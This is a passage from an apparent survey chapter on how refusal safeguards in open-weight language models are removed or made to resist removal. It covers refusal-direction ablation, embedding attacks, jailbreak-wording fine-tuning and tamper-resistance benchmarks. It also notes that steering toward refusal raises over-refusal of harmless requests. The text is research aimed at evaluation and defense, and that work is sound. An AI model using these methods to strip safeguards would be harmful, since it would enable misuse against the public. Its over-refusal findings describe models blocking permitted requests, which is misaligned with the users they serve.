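The study attacked each model by combining a malicious system prompt with prefilling and, separately, by ablating refusal in the model's internal representations. Neither attack changes the weights, and both require fewer resources than fine-tuning. The safeguards remained brittle, and harmful responses increased substantially.

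This is expected for the self-destructive model, because its safeguard responds to training updates and an attacker who never trains the model never triggers it. The result for SafeLM is more informative, because changing pretraining is a much deeper intervention and might have made refusal harder to remove. However, the models are small and each safeguard appears on only one of them, so the study can't show whether the method or the particular model is weak. The findings are consistent with *TamperBench*, in which all 21 models had at least one highly effective attack through their weights or representations. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends that developers test prompts, representations and weights before release, because passing one of these tests is weak evidence of passing the others.

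### Searching for a perturbation

A steering vector usually comes from a comparison someone chose, such as sycophantic answers against frank ones. An attacker can also skip the comparison and let an optimization procedure look for whatever change makes a harmful answer more likely. In general form, the search is for a perturbation $\delta$, no larger than some limit $\epsilon$, that maximizes the probability of a target answer $y$:

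$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \; \log P(y \mid h + \delta)$$

Steering is the special case in which $\delta$ is a fixed vector $\alpha v$. An optimized $\delta$ need not correspond to any concept and can differ at every token.

An attacker can add the perturbation to a hidden activation, which makes it a latent-space attack, or to the input embeddings, the tokens' starting vectors. An attacker who sets the embeddings directly can use any vector, while a typed prompt can produce only those that belong to tokens in the vocabulary. Because embeddings can vary smoothly, the attacker can also search by following gradients instead of swapping words and checking the result.

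Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, found embedding attacks more efficient at producing harmful behavior than text-based attacks or fine-tuning. They also recovered information that unlearning had supposedly deleted. This failure differs from a lost refusal because it means the knowledge was still in the weights.

These attacks do not depend on a refusal direction, so a developer who makes that direction harder to find or reduces its influence might still leave some perturbation that works. Che and colleagues point out that tests using prompts can only put a lower bound on a model's worst possible behavior. Attacks on internals can raise that bound, but a failed search does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists. Developers can also train a model against such perturbations, which is called latent adversarial training. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations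 with Model Tampering Attacks*, a 2025 talk, Stephen Casper said that this training had helped in his own earlier work but had not solved the problem.

### Steering as a safeguard

The same operation can strengthen refusal. The simplest way is to add the refusal direction to every activation, but the model may then also refuse harmless requests, as Gemma did when asked about yoga. Li and colleagues saw the same trade-off with a vector that overlapped with the refusal direction only by accident. It made jailbreaks less successful but sharply increased over-refusal.

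Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, avoid much of this cost by steering only when the input calls for it. Their method uses two vectors. A condition vector $c$ represents a type of input, and a behavior vector $v$ represents the response, such as refusal. In simplified form,

$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha v$$

where $g(h)$ is 1 if the activation resembles $c$ closely enough and 0 otherwise. A provider can then set rules such as refusing whenever the input concerns hate speech or adult content, an example that Lee and colleagues give, and other requests pass through unsteered. The rule is only as good as its detector, of course, and a disguised request that fails to trigger $g$ meets the ordinary model.

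On a hosted service this can be a useful extra layer of defense, because customers send text and can't change $\alpha$, and the provider can add a new rule without retraining the model. The provider does have to test the exact setup it plans to use. *SteeringSafety* evaluated steering methods on three models and found that some combinations of method, model and safety goal severely degraded safety.

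A developer can't enforce steering on a downloaded model, because the user can leave out the steering software as easily as an external filter. A user who keeps the software can reverse the steering. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) warns that a direction that improves safety may increase unsafe behavior when applied with the opposite sign.

A developer could instead write the steering into the weights before release. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) does this with a rank-one edit that pushes activations toward refusal, the reverse of abliteration, and reports more refusals of harmful requests with little loss of ability. Unfortunately, the algebra favors the attacker. Suppose the developer has added any amount $\alpha\hat r$ to an activation, and the attacker then ablates $\hat r$:

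$$(h + \alpha\hat r) - \big(\hat r\cdot(h + \alpha\hat r)\big)\hat r = h - (\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$$

The $\alpha$ cancels, so the result is the same as if the developer had added nothing. A constant addition also doesn't hide the direction at the layer where it is added, because it raises the harmful and harmless averages equally and their difference stays the same. In practice the attacker's estimate of $\hat r$ will differ somewhat from the developer's, so a little of the added refusal may remain. But this built-in steering mainly protects people who use the downloaded model without modifying it.

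## Whether refusal is one direction or many

Ablation cancels anything a developer adds along $\hat r$, so a tampered model keeps refusing only if something outside that direction also produces refusals. Researchers disagree about how much of refusal lies outside it. Some describe refusal as a single direction, some as a cone containing many directions, and some as a direction measured from a particular starting point. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because "refusal is one direction" can mean either that one direction is enough to control refusal or that the model has only one internal representation of it. The first claim can be true even if the second is false.

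### What each account claims

The 2024 experiments support the single-direction account only in the sense that one direction can control refusal. They do not establish whether other directions could control it too.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for such directions. They did not average activations. They used optimization to search for any direction with two properties: adding more of it makes refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests while leaving its harmless answers alone. They then looked for whole regions in which every direction has both properties. Such a region is a concept cone:

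$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

Here $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and $N$ is the dimension of the cone. The weights $\lambda_i$ can't be negative, because a negative weight would subtract refusal. With $N = 2$, the cone is the quarter of a plane between $b_1$ and $b_2$, and any mixture of the two has to work as well as either alone. A cone of two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions, so its dimension is more informative than the number of directions.

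Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The evidence for the larger cones is weaker, because their worst directions removed refusal much less reliably.

Finding a cone does not show that a model has several separate mechanisms for refusing. The cone's basis vectors are at right angles, so ablating one does not change the activation's component along another at that point in the network, as with the vector $s$ in the earlier example. But later layers compute their outputs from the altered activation, so they may also write less along the other direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

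They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Let $h^{(l)}$ be the normal activation at layer $l$, and $h^{(l)}_{-w}$ the activation when direction $w$ is ablated throughout the network. Directions $u$ and $w$ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

$$\cos\big(h^{(l)}, u\big) = \cos\big(h^{(l)}_{-w}, u\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(h^{(l)}, w\big) = \cos\big(h^{(l)}_{-u}, w\big)$$

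The cosine measures how closely an activation aligns with a direction. The condition is that removing either direction does not affect, directly or indirectly, how strongly the model expresses the other.

Several directions in each model came close to meeting this condition and still removed refusals far more often than random directions did. Each additional direction was less effective than the ones before it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together worked better than removing one, and removing enough of them worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. This is fairly good evidence for more than one mechanism, at least in that model. An optimizer might also find effective directions that the model never uses, but Wollschläger and colleagues tested one of the independent directions for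 this possibility. Adversarial text added to a prompt could suppress that direction, and those prompts got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did.

The affine account is about a different matter, the meaning of zero. A linear function of an activation has no constant term, while an affine function may have one. Plain ablation treats a component of zero along $\hat r$ as "no refusal", but *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* argues that nothing justifies this, since activations typically lie far from the origin. The paper measures refusal from a reference point instead, the harmless average $\nu$. Removing refusal then means

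$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r + (\hat r \cdot \nu)\,\hat r$$

In the invented three-number model, the harmless average has a component of about 2.7 along the refusal direction, and the activation $(5, 4, 2)$ has a component of 6. Plain ablation reduces the 6 to 0, which gives $(1, 2, -2)$. The affine version reduces it to about 2.7, which gives roughly $(2.8, 2.9, -0.2)$.

The corrected version produced coherent text in the recurrent network, where plain ablation had produced nonsense. Across ten models, it also controlled refusal more consistently than simply adding a vector. But it uses the same difference in means, and the offset adds no second direction, so the affine account is compatible with refusal having one dimension.

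### Eleven kinds of refusal

Most of this work concerns refusals of harmful requests. Models also decline requests that are incomplete, exceed their abilities, or treat them as human. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computes a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including mistaken refusals of harmless prompts.

The directions for different kinds of refusal are clearly different. The cosine between two of them is typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. The directions for safety-related refusals are closer to each other than to those for incomplete requests or missing abilities.

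Steering with any of these directions, however, has nearly the same effect. As the steering strength increases, the model refuses more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The Gemma test set was balanced so that the model initially refused 50% of each type of prompt. At the reported strength, each of the 11 directions raised refusal to at least 92% for harmful prompts and at least 93% for harmless ones. These high rates are limited evidence of a shared control, because a model that refuses almost everything will behave much the same whatever caused it to refuse. Refusal and over-refusal also rose together at lower strengths, which is better evidence. There was at least one exception, the direction for incomplete requests, which had almost no effect on Qwen's refusal rates.

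The manner of refusing does differ between directions. The direction from prompts that treat the model as a person makes it stress that it isn't human, and the direction from incomplete requests produces short expressions of confusion. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety, and similarly found that adding either direction changed the reason the model gave. Removing part of a direction can also change the manner. In one test, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) removed a group of components of the refusal direction from Gemma-2-9B, which had formally refused every harmful prompt. The model still formally refused 75% of the prompts and deflected another 15%, for instance by changing the topic. The remaining 10% of answers were neither formal refusals nor deflections. A judge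 that looks only for "I cannot" would have counted the deflections as successful attacks.

The 11 directions differ more in their effects when ablated than when used for steering. The table gives the share of previously refused prompts, pooled across kinds, that a model stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Best direction from a single kind | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
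| Direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The top row is hard to reconcile with the paper's other ablation test, which removed nearly all safety refusals. The two tests used different prompts, but that doesn't obviously explain so large a gap, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The bottom row matters more for defense. The mixed direction is still a single direction, despite the paper's title, and removing it suppressed most refusals of every kind in three models from different developers. All three have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may differ.

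Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions needed to reliably induce and suppress a behavior, with little gain from adding more. To ablate several directions at once, they subtract the activation's projection onto the space those directions span. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, refusal of harmful requests had a steering dimensionality of one. Three statistical methods produced distinct directions that worked about equally well.

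However, even five dimensions did not reliably control refusal in general contexts, where the model declined harmless questions because its instructions told it to refuse everything. This is consistent with the behavior of the edited Llama-2 models, which still declined many requests when a system prompt told them to be careful.

### How many directions can act as one control

A made-up rule shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the later layers of the three-number model refuse whenever the first two numbers of an activation, $h_1 + h_2$, add up to more than 3. Adding $(1, 0, 0)$ raises the sum by 1, and so does adding $(0, 1, 0)$. These directions are at right angles, and every mixture of them with positive weights also raises the sum. An experimenter who only steered the model would find a cone of refusal directions, although refusal depends on a single quantity, $h_1 + h_2$.

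Removal depends more on choosing the right direction. For the activation $(5, 4, 2)$, the first two coordinates sum to 9. Ablating $(1, 0, 0)$ gives $(0, 4, 2)$, and the model still refuses because the sum is 4. Ablating $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, the direction halfway between $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, gives $(0.5, -0.5, 2)$. This makes the sum zero, as it would for any activation.

So almost any direction that overlaps with the one the later layers read can push a model toward refusal, but reliably removing refusal requires a direction close to that one. This would explain why the 11 directions behave alike under steering but differently under ablation. It would also explain why the mixed direction works, since averaging over many kinds of refusal keeps what they share and cancels much of what is specific to each.

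*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* offers some direct evidence for this picture. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found a small core of features common to all 11 kinds of refusal, along with many features that were specific to one or a few kinds and matched particular styles or topics, such as legal disclaimers. The core would then account for whether a model refuses, and the specific features mainly for how it refuses. Real models are more complicated than a sum of two numbers, and the independent directions in Gemma 2 2B suggest that at least some models have more than one quantity that determines whether they refuse.

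### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model could also recognize that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, presented in 2025, Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested whether recognition and refusal are separate inside the model. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the full prompt, which includes the chat format's closing markers. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered.

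A difference in means at the earlier position gives a harmfulness direction, whose cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction to a harmless request can make the model refuse, so refusal rates alone can't show that the two directions have different effects. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a request about baking a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

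One weakness of the test is that "No" is itself a refusal-like word. The refusal direction also turned the answer for a harmful request from "Certainly" to "No", which would literally mean that the request is safe. The direction may make such words more likely, which would hide any change in the model's judgment. A reader raised a related objection under the online summary, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, that answering "No" is not declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by directly eliciting refusal words. That concession supports their main conclusion that the direction does not measure harm.

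Other evidence is mixed. *HARC* (2026) found that, across five model families, harmfulness and refusal directions separate only in certain layers. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of 75 training runs, the token that ended the instruction largely explained the readings along the harmfulness direction. A direction read at that token may therefore partly reflect how requests end. The answers about the cake are harder to explain this way, because there the direction changed what the model said about harm.

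The separation between recognizing harm and refusing suggests that an abliterated model can still recognize harmful requests that it no longer refuses. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts suppress refusal without suppressing the model's internal signal of harm, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changes that signal. Abliteration is a different intervention, so these results make the conclusion plausible but do not test it directly.

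On a hosted service, the provider can read the remaining signal of harm and block a request even if the model would have answered it. On Qwen2, a detector of this kind correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion to get past refusal, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. A user who downloads the model can run it without the detector. The signal alone doesn't stop the model from answering, because abliteration removes the part that made the model act on it.

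### Do more dimensions make newer models harder to tamper with?

It is partly true that refusal has several dimensions, but it does not follow that removing one direction leaves the others intact, or that newer models therefore resist removal.

Models represent refusal in several dimensions. Different kinds of refusal have different directions, and Wollschläger and colleagues found cones in every model they tested. But what matters for tampering is how many dimensions are needed to control refusal, and Wang and colleagues found that one was enough for harmful requests.

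The main flaw in the argument is the assumption that removing one direction leaves the others intact. This holds for perpendicular directions at a single point in the network, but ablating one can weaken another in later layers. Even if the others survive, they may not be enough to cause refusal. If refusal depends on several signals and any one of them is sufficient, an attacker has to remove them all. If the model refuses only when all are present, removing any one is enough, and extra signals give the attacker more targets to choose from. A concept cone looks more like the second case, since ablating any single direction in it is supposed to prevent refusal. The independent directions look more like the first, because removing several together worked better than removing one.

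An attacker can remove a space of several dimensions with the same kind of calculation used to remove one. Removing more dimensions can do more damage to the model, and Wang and colleagues found that ablating three or five began to make Qwen2.5-3B incoherent. A defense that forced an attacker to remove many dimensions could therefore be useful, but finding several refusal directions doesn't show that any released model has such a defense.

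The conclusion about newer models also depends on the unstated premise that they have more refusal dimensions than older ones. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared newer and older releases in five pairs and found no uniform increase in difficulty, but the comparison could not show whether the number of dimensions had changed. Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models supported higher-dimensional cones, but those models belong to the same generation. The researchers suggest that larger models have more room for distinct directions because their residual streams are wider, with 5,120 numbers in the 14B version against 1,536 in the 1.5B.

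Training data may matter more than a model's age. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) attributes the concentration of refusal to training examples that begin in repetitive ways. Labunets measures concentration by stable rank, roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors is spread. For the first words that refusal training teaches, the stable rank is $1/f$, where $f$ is the share of examples that begin with the most common token. The stable rank is therefore 1.25 if 80% of refusals begin with the same token, and 10 if ten opening tokens are equally common.

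These figures describe the training targets, and the network's activations may not reflect them exactly. Still, in experiments on a single 1-billion-parameter model, more varied refusal openings went with more widely spread activation changes and made single-direction ablation less effective. If that holds for larger models, an older model trained on varied refusals could be harder to tamper with than a newer one whose refusals always start with an apology.

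## What it means for a safeguard to survive

Varied refusals made ablation less effective in Labunets's small model, but that result alone would not justify relying on them, because ablating a better-chosen direction or a little fine-tuning might still have removed refusal. Whether a safeguard survives depends on what an attacker tries, how much effort they put in, and how well the model works afterward, so a claim of resistance can be checked only if it specifies all three.

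### What a claim of tamper resistance has to state

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard persists under a stated class and budget of tampering. A full claim names the safeguard, such as refusing to help with biological weapons. It names a class of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, which might be all fine-tuning on harmful examples or all edits that remove one direction. It sets a budget $B$ in training steps, computing time or money. It also sets a limit $\epsilon$ on the share of its ability the model can lose before the attack stops counting as a success. The quantity to measure is then

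$$H^{*}(\mathcal{A}, B, \epsilon) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; H\big(a(M)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{cost}(a) \le B, \quad U\big(a(M)\big) \ge (1-\epsilon)\,U(M)$$

Here $M$ is the released model, $a(M)$ is the model after attack $a$, $H$ is a harmfulness score, and $U$ is a score on some test of ability. By this definition, the safeguard is resistant if $H^{*}$ stays low. Adding attacks to the class, raising the budget or loosening the limit can raise $H^{*}$ but never lower it. So a developer can make almost any defense look resistant by testing it against few attacks on a small budget.

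Whether a safeguard survives can depend on the strength of the attack, as tests of Booster show. Booster trains a model to learn less from harmful fine-tuning. *TamperBench* tested it on Qwen3-8B with a weakened attack of at most 64 training steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the undefended model ended at 0.56 and the defended one at 0.07. Under a full-strength version of the same kind of attack, the defended model scored at least 0.82. Saying simply that Booster does or doesn't resist fine-tuning therefore describes only half the experiment. The weak attack is relevant to fine-tuning services, where a customer might well hide a few harmful examples among many harmless ones, but someone with a downloaded copy has no reason to hide anything.

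Casper and colleagues, in a review that *TamperBench* cites, observed that papers on tampering defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defenses last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. This is probably partly because the number of steps is a poor measure of effort. Attackers choose the size of each step and the data it uses, so outside testers can try settings that the defense's designers did not. Che and colleagues raised hazardous-biology scores by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods they tested, with a single step on 64 examples.

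Activation-level tampering uses no training steps, so the attacker's budget has to be measured in computing time or money. A defense does not need to withstand an unlimited budget. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defense can only aim to make tampering onerous. A natural upper limit on the budget is the cost of building an equally capable model without safeguards, because an attacker who can afford that does not need to tamper with someone else's.

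### Average and worst-case results

Suppose a safeguard holds completely against nine attacks and fails completely against a tenth. The average harmfulness score across the ten attacks is 0.1, but an attacker with a downloaded copy of the model can try all ten and keep the version produced by the tenth, which has a score of 1.

The worst case is therefore the result that matters when attackers can choose their attack and retry in private. The average still gives some indication of how much searching an attacker may have to do before something works. This is little reassurance for open weights, since only one person has to do the search.

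A measured worst case also covers only the attacks tested. If the test had omitted the tenth attack, both the average and the worst case would have been zero.

### TamperBench

*TamperBench* comes closer than most studies to measuring $H^{*}$. Its main experiment covers 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defenses.

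Eight of the nine attacks use fine-tuning. Two of these train on harmless text to imitate accidental tampering. The other six train on harmful examples, which are unaltered, translated into French, or written with wording borrowed from jailbreak prompts. The ninth is an embedding attack, which does not change the weights.

For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, the researchers ran an automated search of 40 trials, varying settings such as the length of training. They discarded every trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and kept the most harmful of the rest. The 10% is relative, so a model that began at 45% had to score at least 40.5%. They did not search settings for the embedding attack because each run needed seven to eight times the computing resources of a fine-tuning run.

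The harmfulness score is StrongREJECT, in which a judge model reads each harmful request and the answer to it. The judge records whether the model refused ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), and rates from 1 to 5 how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) the answer is. The score is

$$(1 - r)\cdot\frac{(s-1)+(c-1)}{8}$$

A refusal or an entirely vague and unconvincing answer scores 0, while a detailed, persuasive answer scores 1. After the malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still refused about 10% of requests, and its ratings averaged 4.82 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. Putting these figures into the formula gives $0.9 \times 7.57/8 \approx 0.85$, which matches the model's reported average.

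All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. A model would score 0.74 if it answered four out of five requests and those answers were rated about 4.7, so even the most resistant model failed fairly thoroughly. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

Fine-tuning with one kind of jailbreak wording did the most damage in 14 of the 21 models and had a mean score of 0.84 across all 21. Plain harmful fine-tuning scored nearly as high, at 0.81 to 0.82. The embedding attack affected the larger models comparatively mildly, so a developer who tested only that attack could have reported a much safer model.

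#### Why the limit on lost ability matters

Qwen3-8B originally scored 59% on MMLU-Pro. When the researchers dropped the 10% limit and took the most harmful result, full fine-tuning produced a model that scored 18%. Each question has ten possible answers, so guessing would score about 10%.

StrongREJECT can't detect such a loss by itself, because it rates an answer's detail and persuasiveness without checking whether the answer is correct. The limit excludes models that answer everything but retain little knowledge. The claim has to include this limit because relaxing it from 10% to 20% raised the harmfulness scores, most visibly for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B.

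The 10% cutoff is a convention, and an attacker interested in one narrow task might accept a larger loss on others. The researchers used only 560 questions, so chance could move a score by a couple of points. Still, MMLU-Pro seems to be a reasonable stand-in for general ability. When tampering lowered the MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

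The limit compares a tampered model with the same model before tampering, so it doesn't count any ability the model lost when the defense was added. TAR is a defense that trains a model against simulated attacks. The worst-case harmfulness of its released version was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before anyone attacked it, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

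Low ability can look like resistance in undefended models too. After malicious attacks, the base versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B had average scores of 0.76 and 0.84, respectively. They refused at nearly the same rate, 12% and 10%. The smaller model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were less specific and convincing.

#### What the benchmark leaves out

None of the nine attacks removes a refusal direction, so the benchmark does not measure resistance to the attack that made abliterated models common. Including that attack could have raised the worst-case scores but not lowered them. The main experiment only tests models with up to 8 billion parameters, but preliminary tests suggest that larger models are no more resistant. Harmful fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to a score of 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, both higher than their 8-billion-parameter relatives under the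 same general type of attack.

### Tampering as a test for closed models

Testing a model by tampering with it can also help a developer that never publishes its weights. No tester can try every possible prompt, so Che and colleagues suggest following structural engineers, who design buildings to withstand several times the load they expect. If a model's safeguards hold when a tester changes its weights, they will probably hold against a prompt that nobody has thought of.

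The researchers checked this in their unlearning experiments. They tested 65 models, made up of eight saved versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from each of eight unlearning methods and one model from another group. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. The UK AI Security Institute also ran an attack that the rest of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

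A cautious estimate is useful only if it also separates stronger safeguards from weaker ones. Assuming that every model will fail completely is as cautious as possible, but it gives a developer no information. There is some evidence that tampering results do make this distinction. Models whose safeguards weakened more under mild tampering, such as fine-tuning on harmless text, also tended to do worse under input attacks. The researchers predicted each model's worst result under input attacks from its results on other attacks, and adding tampering attacks to the predictors raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

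That improvement is modest, and the 65 models are less varied than they may appear, since all of them descend from one model and most are snapshots of the same few training runs. In a parallel experiment on refusal, with only nine models, fine-tuning again tended to beat input attacks, but there was no reliable correlation. The evidence therefore supports using tampering to stress-test closed models more than it supports making precise forecasts from the results. Failing such a test also matters less for a closed model than for an open one, whose users can carry out the same attack themselves.

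### Compliance and competence

A model's compliance, meaning its willingness to answer harmful requests, is dangerous only to the extent that the model is competent enough to answer them well. Most published attack success rates measure compliance, so a study can report complete success against a model too weak to help anyone.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured compliance and competence separately. For compliance, they asked models open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and had a judge decide whether each model answered or refused. For competence, they used WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Its questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. To keep refusal out of the result altogether, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the letters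 A to D and took the highest as its answer. They then multiplied the two measures:

$$E = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}, \qquad \text{safety gap} = E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}$$

The table gives the biology results for each model as released ("before") and after someone has removed its safeguards ("after"). The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. The attack is directional ablation except for the models marked with an asterisk. For those, ablation was unavailable or failed, so the figures come from fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples.

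| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | $E$, before → after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.57 → 0.56 | 0.02 → 0.67 | 0.01 → 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.03 → 0.85 | 0.02 → 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.00 → 0.98 | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.99 | 0.15 → 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1 405B* | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |
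| Qwen-2.5 0.5B* | 0.51 → 0.45 | 0.74 → 0.51 | 0.38 → 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.75 → 0.92 | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.75 → 0.74 | 0.43 → 0.99 | 0.32 → 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.20 → 1.00 | 0.16 → 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.98 | 0.18 → 0.82 | 0.65 |

Ablation barely changed accuracy in any model, and it raised compliance to close to 100% in every model with at least 7 billion parameters. This agrees with the earlier evidence that refusal training leaves knowledge in place. Ablation was more effective than fine-tuning on the harmful examples. In Llama-3.1 8B, fine-tuning reached 73% compliance and lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions from 0.93 to 0.70, while ablation reached 98% compliance and left quality at 0.92.

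Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with scale, which is true overall in both families but not at every increase in size. In the table, the Llama gap is largest at 8 billion parameters, because the 70B model already answered 18% of the questions before tampering and the 405B model was tested with a different attack. With the fine-tuning attack on all five Llama models, the gaps are 0.32, 0.45, 0.53, 0.49 and 0.65, from the smallest model to the largest.

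A wider gap also doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous tampered model. The gap grew by 0.55 from Qwen-2.5 1.5B to 72B, but more than half of that came from the larger model's better refusals before tampering. The gap is best read as how much a test of the released model understates what a tampered copy can do. The "after" value of $E$ is more informative about the danger itself, and it rose from 0.60 to 0.82 in the Qwen models.

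Even that value is rough. WMDP questions have four options, so a fully compliant model that guessed every answer would score about 0.25. Multiplying the two measures also assumes that a model answers harmful practical questions as well as it answers harmless exam questions. If it answers the harmful ones less well, $E$ is too high, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

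Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) attacked the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of several million dollars, but who can't build a comparable model from scratch.

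The researchers first removed refusal with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever it complied with an unsafe request. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a difficult science test. Unlike most tampering studies, they then tried to increase the model's competence by training it on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking exercises with a computer terminal.

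After biology training, the altered model scored above the human expert baseline of 20% on a test that asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero on the same test because it refused to answer. The altered model remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that task.

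OpenAI mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two performed about equally.

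The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The original model had never refused these exercises, and the extra training improved results slightly at most. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints.

These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The researchers had removed its refusals almost completely, and the altered copy still wasn't capable enough to reach the High level. The case for release therefore depended on the model's limited capabilities, not on its refusals surviving tampering.

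OpenAI also considered marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what is already available. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The researchers hadn't fine-tuned those competitors, so the comparison probably exaggerates what the altered gpt-oss added. But the researchers used fairly little training data and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because many releases that each add very little could together reach a dangerous level.

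### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A developer who argues that a model is safe because its abilities are limited has to make that argument again for each new model. How long such arguments will keep working depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind closed models by one general measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score. The leading open-weight model on December 3, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and Kimi's was only 64 days when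 its weights came out in November. The measure also excludes models that companies keep private, so the lag behind the strongest existing models may be longer.

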